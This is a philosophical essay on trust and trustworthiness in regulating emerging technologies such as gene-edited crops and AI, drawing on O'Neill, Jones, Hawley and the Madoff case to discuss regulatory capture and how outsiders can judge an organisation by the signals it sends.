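# Trust and trustworthiness in the governance of emerging technologies

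## What is the difference between trust and trustworthiness?

Trust is an attitude of relying on another party to do something while accepting that they could let you down. Trustworthiness is a property of the party being relied on. A person or an organisation is trustworthy in some matter if it is competent to do what others rely on it to do and committed to doing it, whether or not anyone notices. Ideally, people would trust everyone who is trustworthy and nobody else. In practice, they often trust those who are not trustworthy or fail to trust those who are, because they can misjudge another party's competence or commitment.

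Philosophers developed the distinction mainly for individuals, but it also applies to the governance of emerging technologies. Governance covers the laws that apply to a new technology, the regulators who enforce them, the technical standards that engineers and certifiers follow, and the voluntary commitments that developers make. Most of the people affected by genetically modified food, and later by artificial intelligence (AI), do not belong to the organisations that build and oversee the technology.

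Those outsiders cannot avoid depending on the insiders. A shopper cannot test a modified soybean for allergens, and a loan applicant does not choose the software that the bank uses to process the application. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, observes that people can refuse many consumer goods they dislike but cannot opt out of public goods or public harms. People who try to check for themselves face what O'Neill, in a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, describes as opaque institutions and arcane expertise. The problem is acute for AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) starts from the premise that most AI systems are opaque and argues that a company's internal governance, though necessary, does not by itself give a reliable signal to those who must decide which systems to adopt,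 regulate or rely on.

More checking does not remove the need for trust. Auditors scrutinise accounts and police officers investigate crimes, but O'Neill asks whether they are trustworthy too. Even elaborate safeguards depend at some point on somebody's word. In her view, people need trust precisely because all guarantees are incomplete, and anyone who had proof could do without it. A regulator therefore changes whom the public has to trust, and for what.

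### Trusting someone to do something

People rarely trust anyone completely. Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X, a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from the political theorist Russell Hardin. O'Neill, for example, might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and her bank with a current account but not with her life savings. Similarly, "the public trusts the food regulator" is incomplete without saying what the public trusts it to do. A citizen might trust an agency to run honest laboratory tests but not to act quickly on a bad result.

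Some philosophers deny that the three-part form is the basic one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports Paul Faulkner's argument that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind, so "A trusts B" must be more basic. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, which hardly anyone would analyse as Antony loving Cleopatra for some further thing. These objections are reasonable, but they rely on intimate relationships. A stranger's dealings with a regulator or a software company mostly involve particular tasks, so the three-part form suits them well, even if some people have blanket confidence in, say, their country's scientists.

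Trust involves reliance, and most philosophers think it involves something more. If a shelf gives way and a vase breaks, the owner who relied on the shelf may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper shaped much of the later debate, distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed.

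Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Katherine Hawley argues that it is commitment. In her example, a colleague habitually brings too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities, but you have no complaint on the day the portions are right. If you had been planning to share lunch and the colleague had gone along with the plan, the colleague would owe you an apology for bringing nothing to share. The same distinction applies to companies. One firm tests every product before sale because testing happens to be cheap that year, while another has publicly promised to do so. Customers may rely on both firms, but if both stop testing, only the second has betrayed its customers' trust.

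Trust also involves accepting vulnerability, which creates a tension with oversight. Someone who lends a car on condition that the borrower drives straight home, and then secretly follows the whole way, has stopped trusting the borrower. Beyond some threshold, monitoring replaces trust with reliance. Nobody has established where that threshold lies, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that trust can survive negligible monitoring or a precaution such as extra insurance. So the public can trust a company that also faces inspections. If the inspections were so complete that the company had no discretion left, its own trustworthiness would hardly matter, and the outcome would depend mainly on the inspectors.

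Philosophers agree that a trustworthy party must be both competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do. They disagree about whether the willingness must come from a particular motive, a question that is harder to answer when the party is a corporation.

Distrust is a settled judgement that someone will fail or betray you, which is more than the absence of trust. A person can decline to rely on a colleague because she is overworked without distrusting her, and she would have no reason to take offence. She would have a reason if she learned that the refusal came from groundless suspicion. It is also possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. Much of the public presumably has neither attitude towards a regulator it has never heard of, so a low trust score for such a body need not mean hostility.

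### Four combinations

Since trust and trustworthiness vary separately, there are four ways for them to combine.

In a 2013 TED talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives an ordinary example of well-placed trust. The shop where she buys her socks promises to take them back, and when she returns a pair, the staff give her the money or another colour without asking questions. She trusts the shop to do this, and the shop is trustworthy in the matter.

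O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is Bernard Madoff, the American financier who confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. His clients trusted him with billions of dollars that he was not investing, which she calls "too much trust".

People also withhold trust from those who deserve it. In her lecture on auditing O'Neill sets beside Madoff the parents, particularly in Germany and Britain, who refused the MMR vaccine for their children in the mistaken belief that it was more dangerous than measles. They put their own children and other people's at risk. (A vaccine makes no commitments and cannot betray anyone, so strictly speaking the parents' distrust fell on the people who tested and recommended it.)

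The remaining case is the untrustworthy person whom people rightly refuse to trust, and Madoff is again an example. H. David Kotz was Inspector General of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, when it emerged that the agency had missed the fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that numerous private firms had looked into Madoff's operation and concluded that investing with him was unwise. The firms had no legal power to demand documents, but they did not believe that a common and fairly unsophisticated strategy could produce his returns, or that he could be trading options in such volume when no trading partners could be found. Madoff was equally untrustworthy to everyone in these years, but whether an investor trusted him depended on what that investor knew and bothered to check.

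### Justified trust and well-grounded trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trustee is trustworthy. The first depends on the truster's reasons and the second on facts about the trustee, so either can occur without the other. Some of Madoff's victims, for example, were not foolish to trust him, even though he was untrustworthy.

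The SEC's part in the affair shows how trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Between 1992 and 2008, the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff. A 2005 version of one complaint was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about thirty warning signs. The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations but never verified his trades through an independent third party. In one examination, an official did write to the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades, was told that his account showed no activity for the period, and did not follow up. Investors could not see any of this. They could see that the regulator had looked and found no fraud, and Kotz found that this reassured people who had been hesitating. Madoff himself brought up the SEC's scrutiny when clients had doubts.

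The strength of this reason for trust depended on the investor. A retired teacher had little basis for second-guessing a federal agency, but a professional fund manager had less excuse, because two published articles had questioned the returns in 2001 and competitors were drawing the right conclusion from the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. Evidence that justifies trust for one person may not justify it for another who could easily have found out more.

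The opposite case is trusting a trustworthy party for no good reason. O'Neill mocks advertisements that claim 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, pointing out that they can. If the biscuits are excellent and the manufacturer is scrupulous, a shopper persuaded by the slogan has well-grounded trust but almost no justification for it. The same reasoning would have led that shopper to trust Madoff, who also had many satisfied customers.

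Philosophers disagree about what people need for their trust to be justified. Some hold that people must be able to give their reasons. Others think it is enough that their trust comes from a reliable process, even one they could not describe. The disagreement matters for laypeople and technical regulators, because few citizens could say why they trust an aviation authority. On the more lenient view, their trust may still be rational if it comes from a source that tends to be accurate, such as a press that reports crashes and failed inspections. The stricter view is more intuitive when the stakes are high.

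Evidence about trustworthiness is also worse than evidence about most things, because the people being assessed may try to mislead the assessor, unlike the rocks a geologist studies. O'Neill notes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness or they fail at once. Madoff, for example, cited the regulator's examinations, which had failed to detect his fraud, to win over investors.

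### O'Neill's case against "more trust"

For more than twenty years, O'Neill has used these distinctions to argue against the common claims that trust has declined, that society should have more of it, and that institutions should rebuild it.

In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill pointed out that most of the evidence for a decline in trust came from opinion polls about whether people trust whole professions. Someone asked about doctors has to give one answer that averages their judgements of good and bad doctors, in matters where doctors are competent and matters where they are not. In the TED talk, she imagines someone asking whether you trust fishmongers. The sensible reply is "To do what?" She adds that the polls show little decline anyway, since judges and nurses still scored well and politicians and journalists still scored badly, as they had twenty years earlier.

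In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill also argues that people trust more than they say, because they tell pollsters that they distrust companies and professions but still drink the tap water, take the medicines and complain when an operation is late. This is the weakest step in her argument. She concedes that conduct proves little where people have no alternative, and the alternatives she gives, bottled water or organic food, cost money. Even a free choice may show only what writers on technology call public acceptance, a willingness to use or tolerate something. Such acceptance doesn't require trust in those behind it, since people can rely on a water company in the same way they rely on a shelf.

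The rest of O'Neill's argument holds even if polls measure attitudes perfectly, because they still wouldn't show whether those attitudes were well placed. People often distrust the trustworthy and believe the untrustworthy. More trust would have made Madoff's fraud larger. O'Neill calls increasing trust "a stupid aim" and argues instead for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she finds it puzzling that so much research studies generic attitudes without considering whether they are deserved. She thinks such findings are popular with political parties and advertisers because they help those who want to influence the people holding the attitudes, but they are little help to a person deciding whom to trust.

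Someone deciding whether to trust needs to judge trustworthiness, and O'Neill says to look for competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. A person can have some of these qualities without the others. O'Neill has friends who are competent and honest but so forgetful that she would not ask them to post a letter, and others who sincerely overrate what they can do. The qualification "in the matter at hand" matters a lot with new technologies. A biotechnology firm might be superb at editing plant genes but know little about how the altered plant spreads in the wild, so its skill at editing would be poor evidence of its competence on the plant's spread.

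O'Neill's criteria are not a theory of trust. The University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work and its influence, makes clear that she asks when to place trust and leaves aside what trust is. In the lecture on auditing she adds motivation to the three criteria, which suggests that she never meant the list to be final. But the criteria do direct attention to the organisation's conduct and away from the public's mood. They also change the institution's task. Other people give trust, so an institution cannot rebuild it by its own efforts. It can only be trustworthy and offer outsiders evidence of this that they can use, which is difficult to find.

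### The technology, the developer and the regulator

People who talk about trusting a new technology may mean trusting the technology itself, the organisation that builds it, or the body that regulates it. Only the last two clearly fit the definition of trust. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things with wills, among which she counts firms and government bodies. She also leaves room for artificial agents, so her principle does not settle whether some future AI system might qualify. For a crop, a vaccine or a medical scanner, asking "Can I trust it?" means asking whether it works as expected and whether the people who vouch for it are honest and competent.

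Policy writing on AI tends to conflate trust, which is an attitude, with trustworthiness, which is a property. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) objects that the dominant regulatory and technical frameworks treat trust as a property of systems, something to engineer, measure and certify. "Trustworthy AI" has nonetheless become a term of art. An international technical specification cited in *Update Opacity* (2026) defines a system's trustworthiness as its ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations.

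Opinion polls blur the objects of trust further. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys on the subject, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The headline figure, in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, was that 46% were willing to trust AI, although 66% already used it with some regularity. That figure doesn't specify what people would trust AI to do, which is O'Neill's question, or whom they would be trusting. One unwilling respondent may have thought that chatbots invent facts. Another may have been satisfied with the answers but expected the company to misuse personal data, and a third may have doubted that any government would step in. A more accurate chatbot would address only the first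 concern. The gap between use and trust is also hard to interpret. It fits O'Neill's suspicion that people trust more than they admit, but it fits equally well with people using a tool at work while remaining wary of it.

Attitudes to the three objects influence one another. *Conditional Values* (2026) reviews research linking public trust in AI to attitudes towards governments and corporations, and much of the literature assumes that trust passes from institutions to the technology. Madoff's investors made a similar transfer when they took the SEC's examinations as a reason to trust him. But Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar found in 2024 that distrust of other humans can, under some conditions, raise trust in AI. A rise in the headline figure for trust in AI might therefore reflect better technology, more confidence in its makers or regulators, or less faith in the people it would replace.

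## What would make an organisation trustworthy?

Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond competence, and each answer suggests a different way to design and check a regulator.

A hypothetical agency decides which gene-edited crops farmers may plant. It has good scientists but gets very little money from parliament, so it charges seed companies a fee for each application, and one large company pays half of the total. Shoppers rely on the agency to reject unsafe crops, although most of them have never heard of it and none of them can choose a different regulator. This kind of funding is common. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, is funded by fees from financial firms.

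### Four accounts of trustworthiness

The political theorist Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, explains most trustworthiness by self-interest. On his account, if Ann trusts Bob, she thinks that he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reason to take her interests seriously. Hardin says that Bob "encapsulates" Ann's interests in his. The account works well for people who know little about each other's characters, and it is easy to apply to organisations. Even without feelings, a company has reasons to keep its customers, because it has revenues and a reputation and usually outlasts its employees' careers.

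The main objection is that such a party serves other people's interests only while it benefits from doing so. Hardin uses a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an army officer lends army funds to a merchant, Trifonov, and both men profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies the arrangement ever existed. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, apparently a draft of Karen Jones's 2012 article on the subject, uses the story against Hardin, arguing that Trifonov never treated the officer's dependence on him as a reason to repay, only as a temporary guide to where his own profit lay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has encapsulated enough of their interests to count as trustworthy in Hardin's sense, but the women would disagree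 if they knew why he had hired them.

The crop agency also has relationships it wants to continue, but they are with the companies that pay it, not with shoppers, who have no fee to withhold. So Hardin's account gives a reason to worry about the agency before anyone examines its staff's character. The worry would be smaller if the companies needed a strict regulator, perhaps because foreign buyers accept only crops approved by a respected agency. Even then, shoppers would be protected only as long as the export market lasted.

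Annette Baier argues that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, rather than on their fear, their habits or a motive unrelated to the person trusting. This would explain the sense of betrayal that distinguishes trust from mere reliance. But relying on goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers to give honest directions without supposing that the strangers care about them, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Goodwill is also hard to define. If it means friendly feeling, it excludes the conscientious doctor who dislikes a patient, but if it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, Jones argues, it becomes a label for any decent motive.

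Organisations are a further difficulty for Baier's account. According to Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Baier said explicitly that it cannot easily accommodate them. The crop agency's staff have feelings even though the agency has none, but their goodwill may go to the wrong people. They never meet the shoppers, but they meet the seed companies' scientists at every hearing and may come to like them.

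Jones once held a goodwill account but later replaced it with a simpler one. She defines trustworthiness as a relation between two parties in some domain of activity. B is trustworthy towards A in a domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and, if A were to count on B there, B would treat A's doing so as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on. Counting on people means making plans based on an expectation about them that will leave you worse off if it proves false. A compelling reason can be outweighed, but not easily, so a trustworthy party either does what it was counted on to do or has a good excuse.

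This definition explains why so many motives have seemed compatible with trustworthiness. Friendship, professional conscience and compassion can each lead someone to think "she's counting on me" and to act on it. Fear cannot, because frightened people keep careful track of what others expect of them but stop responding once they believe they will escape punishment. Jones's account also suits large modern societies because it does not require people to share values or a long history.

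One problem with Jones's test for trustworthiness is that people can count on others without any right to do so. The headteacher of the school next door to Hawley lets the children out at midday, and Hawley relies on their noise to remind her to take a lunch break. The headteacher wouldn't betray Hawley by keeping them in one day. Yet a headteacher who knew of Hawley's habit and gave it little weight would fail Jones's test in this matter, which seems harsh.

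Jones can answer part of this with her idea of rich trustworthiness, which adds communication. B is richly trustworthy towards A if and only if two conditions hold. First, B must be willing and able to signal reliably to A the domains in which B is competent and would treat A's counting on B as a compelling reason to act accordingly. Second, there must be some domains in which B will respond to A's dependence. Reliable signalling includes being accurate about one's limits, so a richly trustworthy headteacher who heard about the lunch breaks would tell Hawley to buy an alarm clock rather than rely on them.

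Different people may also count on the same party for incompatible things. In Jones's example, a genocidal army counts on a spy within its command to help its cause, while the resistance counts on the spy to stop the army. The spy can be trustworthy to only one of them. Jones concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue, because it can require letting down someone who is counting on you, whereas honesty never requires anyone to lie. The crop agency faces a milder conflict between the seed companies, which count on a quick answer, and the shoppers, who count on a careful one.

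Hawley's own account avoids some of these problems by basing trustworthiness on commitments. *Trust and Trustworthiness*, a paper by J. Adam Carter that shares its title with Hardin's book, describes trustworthiness in her 2019 version as a disposition to avoid unfulfilled commitments. The headteacher has nothing to fulfil because she never undertook to remind anybody about lunch. Because the definition is negative, a person or organisation can fall short either by breaking a commitment or by taking on one they cannot keep. The crop agency would become less trustworthy as soon as it announced that its four inspectors would visit every field in the country.

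Of the four accounts, this one applies most easily to organisations, which routinely make commitments in contracts, licences and published rules. Its weakness is that someone can keep a commitment by luck or for the wrong reason. In *Trusting groups*, Matthew Bennett (2023) imagines a friend who promises to join you at the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else in the party. She has kept her promise to you, but this doesn't show that she is trustworthy. Bennett therefore requires that the commitment motivate the person. He also notes that people trust a good colleague to do more than the minimum. If the crop agency's rules list three allergens and one of its scientists notices a fourth, an agency that tests only for the three has kept its specific commitments, but most shoppers would still feel let down.

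### How a body without feelings can be committed

Bennett requires that a trustee be motivated by its commitments. He argues that an organisation can meet this requirement even though it has no mind, because it needs only three fairly modest capacities, none of which requires consciousness. It must be able to take on commitments, as a company does when it opens a factory and becomes subject to pollution limits. It must be able to understand those commitments and act on them. And it must be able to respond to reasons that other people give it, as a trade union can when its members argue against its strategy and it changes course.

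An organisation's commitments also do not reduce to those of its staff. Bennett observes that people can be confident in an institution through a complete change of personnel, or without knowing who works there. Conversely, a bureaucracy can be so dysfunctional that it thwarts the good people who work in it. Suppose the crop agency has a rule that a safety objection from any reviewer stops an approval until somebody has answered it in writing. The rule can outlast the scientist who proposed it. The agency meets Jones's definition if managers apply the rule to the largest company's seeds as strictly as to anyone else's, rather than quietly waiving it for important applicants, because the agency then takes the shoppers' dependence into account in its decisions whoever is on duty.

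An organisation also has to find out what people are counting on it for. Alfano and Huijts address this problem in *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), which extends Jones's definitions to companies and public bodies. They point out that information about people's needs passes through intermediaries before it reaches decision-makers, and that each step adds opportunities for noise and bias. In a village, gossip and shared experience keep the number of intermediaries small. Regulators and industry representatives cannot share the experiences of everyone who depends on them, so Alfano and Huijts instead recommend giving affected people a say in decisions, providing honest and timely information on the matters that worry them, and having a diverse staff, especially at the top.

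Alfano and Huijts present these policies mainly as ways to signal trustworthiness, but the policies can also make an organisation more trustworthy, because vulnerable people often know things about their own situation that officials don't. A Dutch project to store carbon dioxide underground lacked such policies, and critics who feared genuine risks had their fears labelled emotional and irrational. An organisation that dismisses people's fears is unlikely to learn what they depend on it to prevent. Knowledge isn't enough, though. As Alfano and Huijts note, someone can know all about another person's needs without treating them as a reason to act.

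They also make trustworthiness a matter of degree. A body can be trustworthy towards more or fewer people, in more or fewer fields, and can give more or less weight to their dependence on it. The crop agency may be very trustworthy towards farmers on yields but much less so towards people with rare allergies.

### Reliable institutions without trust

Some people would say that commitment is irrelevant. They would argue that institutions, unlike individuals, have no conscience, but will behave properly if their incentives and constraints are well designed, whatever their staff care about. Suppose that courts can overturn the crop agency's decisions, outside auditors recheck a tenth of its approvals, and officials who conceal data lose their pensions. A shopper could then rely on the agency as a driver relies on a well-made car. On this view, "trust" is the wrong word for the shopper's attitude,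 and reliability is what matters.

Hawley argues for this conclusion in a 2017 paper. Philosophers separate trust from reliance largely because trust makes betrayal and resentment appropriate. Hawley thinks resentment towards an organisation can usually be better directed at the people who designed it, ran it or failed to oversee it. You can resent them without knowing who they are, just as you can resent whoever sprayed graffiti on your front door. When no individual is to blame, people can still be angry about living in a society whose institutions work badly. She compares an organisation's public statements to readings from a complex machine, whose designers and operators can be responsible for its accuracy without personally vouching for each reading.

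Her other argument is that the word "trustworthy" is useful for individuals because it picks out the particular matters in which they owe others reliability. Hawley cannot require everyone to read all her published works, for example, so nobody is untrustworthy for neglecting them. But citizens can require public institutions to be reliable in every respect that matters to citizens, so the word is less useful for institutions. Hawley tentatively concludes that people would lose little by speaking of groups as reliable instead, though she does not deny that groups can be trustworthy.

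Even Hardin, who bases trustworthiness on interests, agrees that incentives can be strong enough to make trust irrelevant. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell, 2004) cites his example of a man holding a gun to your head. The man does not trust you to obey, because he is already certain that obeying is in your interest.

Bennett accepts much of what Hawley says about resentment. He allows that anger at BP over the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, which killed eleven workers, may be less like indignation towards a person than like anger at a malfunctioning machine. But he thinks the distinction between trust and reliance does not depend on resentment. A corrupt politician may rely on feeble anti-corruption bodies to leave him alone, but it would be odd to say he trusts them. Someone who disapproves of the profit motive may still have relied on drug companies to produce a Covid vaccine quickly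 because there was money in it. In both cases people predict what an organisation will do without believing that it is committed to doing what it should.

Bennett argues that motives have value of their own, even if the vaccine arrives whatever the motive. Voters would rather see a party carry out its manifesto because it believes in the policies than because it fears a backlash. That may be true of parties, but a shopper who wants safe food has less reason to care why the agency provides it.

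A better answer, at least for regulators, is that incentives rarely cover everything. The auditors recheck one approval in ten, and they can only compare the agency's work with existing standards. When a new kind of crop raises a risk that no standard mentions, the outcome depends on whether the agency looks for problems that nobody would have blamed it for missing. Tighter monitoring may not help. Bennett cites O'Neill's warning that it can encourage dishonesty, and C. Thi Nguyen's that it can discourage valuable work which experts find hard to justify to the public. Hawley's view is most convincing for tasks that outsiders can measure, such as answering applications within ninety days, but the agency's commitments matter when decisions call for judgement.

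Good incentives and commitment are compatible. Jones thinks most people are "almost trustworthy" in many matters, meaning that they recognise that others are counting on them but give more weight to competing concerns. Reducing a conflict of interest can therefore make such people trustworthy without changing their characters. If the seed companies paid a flat annual levy into a fund that Parliament shared out, the crop agency's reviewers would no longer have to choose between a careful decision and next year's salaries. This would remove a reason for carelessness, though it would not force the reviewers to be careful.

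### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit.

Hilary Sutcliffe's report *Trust & Tech Governance* comes from TIGTech, a project on trust in the governance of technology that had support from the World Economic Forum and money from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. She lists five conditions that allow capture, though she announces six. Regulators may become too friendly with firms. They may lack expertise and depend on firms for information, or take short cuts that leave enforcement to the firms. Corrupt firms may bribe regulators or bully them with threats to jobs, and powerful firms may avoid jurisdictions whose rules they dislike.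 Sutcliffe considers the risk greater in newer, collaborative forms of regulation, such as sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

Most of these conditions do not involve corruption. Suppose the largest seed company mentions that it may file its next applications in a neighbouring country, which would cost the crop agency half its income. Nobody offers a bribe, but over the next few years reviewers ask the company fewer questions and accept more of its own test data. They could defend each decision separately, and the scientists are as competent as before.

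A captured agency may pass all four tests of trustworthiness if the company it regulates applies them. The agency has an interest in keeping the company's business, its staff feel goodwill towards the company's scientists, it treats the company's deadlines as compelling reasons, and it meets them. But shoppers also depend on the agency. A regulator's trustworthiness therefore has to mean trustworthiness towards the people it exists to protect, and a high opinion of the regulator among the firms it oversees is weak evidence of that.

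An agency can be funded by application fees without being captured by the companies that pay them. Taxpayer funding has risks too, since a minister who wants more crop exports can cut the budget of an agency that keeps rejecting applications. Replacing the fees with a levy would remove only one route to capture. The agency would still depend on the companies for information if they employed nearly everyone who understood the newest gene-editing methods.

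### Two practical lists

Organisations that want to be trustworthy usually turn to a checklist rather than a philosophical definition. The most influential checklist in management research comes from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They trace it to three qualities in the trusted party: ability, which is skill relevant to the task; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit; and integrity, which is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable.

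Benevolence is close to Baier's goodwill, and integrity partly resembles Hawley's keeping of commitments. The principles must be acceptable because an agency that consistently put its income first would be following a principle, but no shopper would credit it with integrity. Mayer and his colleagues focused mainly on relationships between two parties at work, such as an employee and a manager, and on what the truster perceives. Madoff's clients presumably saw ability, benevolence and integrity in him until he confessed. The model explains why they trusted him, but it was not meant to show whether they were right to do so.

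TIGTech's list is longer, and Sutcliffe wrote it with regulators of new technology in mind.

| Driver | What Sutcliffe means by it | Nearest quality in the Mayer model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Serving the public interest in purpose, process and outcomes | Benevolence |
| Competence | Delivering what people expect, reliably and consistently | Ability |
| Respect | Treating others as equals and taking their concerns seriously | Benevolence, in part |
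| Integrity | Being honest, accountable, impartial and independent of vested interests | Integrity |
| Inclusion | Involving other people and working with them | None |
| Fairness | Justice and equality in procedures, enforcement and outcomes | Integrity, in part |
| Openness | Being transparent and accessible in processes and explanations | None |

The TIGTech team based this list on literature from psychology, neuroscience, sociology and other fields, and on consultations with more than a hundred people from universities, business and the public sector. They consulted people individually, in groups and at a workshop in London in October 2019. They found participants through recommendations and conferences and by writing to authors whose work they had read, and they kept adding people until no new ideas emerged. They then sent drafts to participants for comment and correction. Sutcliffe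 reports a "remarkable consensus" across very different fields.

This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it cannot show that the seven drivers cause trust, let alone that they amount to trustworthiness. Most participants had a professional interest in the subject, and many were recommended by other participants, which makes their agreement less surprising. Citizens' views came from earlier research, including nineteen public dialogues on emerging technologies and forums held by Britain's Food Standards Agency. The number seven seems to have been partly an editorial decision, since one passage of the published report still refers to "the 10 Trust Drivers". None of this makes the list wrong, and Sutcliffe admits that most of its items are so familiar as to be almost banal.

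The word "driver" is a more serious problem. A driver of trust is something that leads people to trust, and Sutcliffe does not clearly separate being trustworthy from being seen as trustworthy. One way to separate them is to ask whether each item would help the crop agency protect shoppers even if no shopper ever heard about it.

Competence, intent and integrity would clearly make an organisation trustworthy. An agency with poor scientists will approve unsafe crops by mistake, and one that does not aim at the public interest, or is not independent of the companies, may approve them knowingly. These three qualities also come closest to O'Neill's competence, honesty and reliability. However, she does not separately list whose interests a body serves, which is the quality most in doubt for a fee-funded regulator.

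Whether an agency must be fair to be trustworthy depends on what people rely on it to do. A small seed company relies on it to judge every application by the same standard, so unfairness would make the agency untrustworthy to that company even if every approved crop were safe. Shoppers benefit less directly from fairness. They would be in danger if the agency were lenient with its largest payer, but not if it were needlessly strict with everyone else.

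Respect and inclusion can make an agency more trustworthy, but they can also win it trust it has not earned. If the agency listens to people with allergies and changes its tests, it becomes better at protecting them, for the reason that Alfano and Huijts give. But Sutcliffe also reports that people are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them if they feel officials have treated them with respect. A captured agency could exploit this by holding courteous public meetings about crops it had already decided to approve. Sutcliffe warns against such "tick box" exercises, mainly because they waste time and miss opportunities. The greater danger is that a well-run exercise leads people to trust an agency that has not listened to them.

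Openness contributes least to trustworthiness in the basic sense. An agency that published nothing could still have excellent scientists who rejected every dangerous crop. It would meet Jones's definition of trustworthiness but not her definition of rich trustworthiness, and shoppers would have no good way to distinguish it from a captured agency that also published nothing. Openness may improve conduct indirectly, since officials who expect outsiders to read their reasoning have a motive to take more care. But if the agency published every document and still approved whatever its largest payer submitted, the crops would be no safer until someone with the power to object read the documents.

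## How can outsiders tell whether an organisation deserves trust?

Two crop agencies could each publish a statement of values, an annual report and photographs of scientists at work, even if the first rejects dangerous crops and the second approves whatever its largest payer submits. A shopper who looked them up would see the same things in both cases. The second agency has at least as much reason as the first to publish such material, since it would lose its standing if people could see how it worked.

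### Signals and mimicry

*Trust in Signs* (2001), by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, analyses how people judge whether others are trustworthy. As the sociologist Jens Beckert explains in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, their theory centres on the distinction between "krypta" and "manifesta". Krypta are the hidden qualities that make a party trustworthy, such as honesty. Manifesta are the things other people can observe, such as clothes, body language, investments or a corporate logo. Nobody can see honesty, so people have to infer it from signals, meaning observable acts or statements. But a dishonest party who knows which signals people look for can display them too, which Bacharach and Gambetta call mimicry. Anyone deciding whether to trust must therefore judge both whether the signals are genuine and what they would indicate if they were.

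One solution comes from the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers use diplomas to choose staff. A diploma helps an employer only if good employees find it easier to get than bad ones do. In general, a signal is reliable if it is easy enough to send for those who have the quality it indicates, but too hard for opportunists. A marble headquarters is expensive, but it costs an honest bank and a fraudulent one about the same, so it does not help depositors tell them apart.

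A guarantee can be a sign of trustworthiness. Przepiorka and Diekmann point out in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* that a dealer who knowingly sells bad used cars cannot afford to offer a three-year guarantee. They also work out how much a signal must cost if the sender pays for it in advance. Their model has long-term traders, who expect to keep dealing with the same customer, and short-term traders, who do not. The signal separates the two if it costs more than a short-term trader would gain from one betrayal but less than a long-term trader would gain from the whole relationship. For example, if a cheat could make £2,000 from one bad sale and an honest trader could make £10,000 from years of repeat business, only the honest trader would spend £3,000 to win the customer's trust.

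Beckert cites the economist Partha Dasgupta, who points out that a dishonest party may be able to invest more in looking trustworthy than an honest one. Both then send the same signal, and outsiders learn nothing from it. Beckert adds that as organisations learn what their audiences look for, they produce more of it, until outsiders can hardly tell the signals apart. He concludes that the link between signals and hidden qualities is much looser than signalling theory requires. Bacharach and Gambetta also discuss imperfect signals at length, so they and Beckert disagree mostly about how often reliable signals exist.

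*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models mimicry as a game in which the amount of deception and the effort spent on detecting it depend on each other. When almost nobody cheats, checking is a waste of time, but when people stop checking, cheating becomes worthwhile. In equilibrium, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how badly the mimics want to succeed. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may be rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide.

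This result offers little reassurance about the crop agency, because each shopper has only a small stake in its honesty and is unlikely to investigate it. Unless someone with more at stake checks, a captured agency can imitate a good one with little risk of being caught.

### When the evidence is good enough

A foreign supermarket chain has more to lose. It must decide whether to accept the agency's approvals or pay for its own tests. The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treats such a decision as a bet. Let p be the probability that the agency is trustworthy, G the chain's gain if it trusts the agency and the agency is trustworthy, and L its loss if the agency is not. Trusting is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

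p > L / (G + L)

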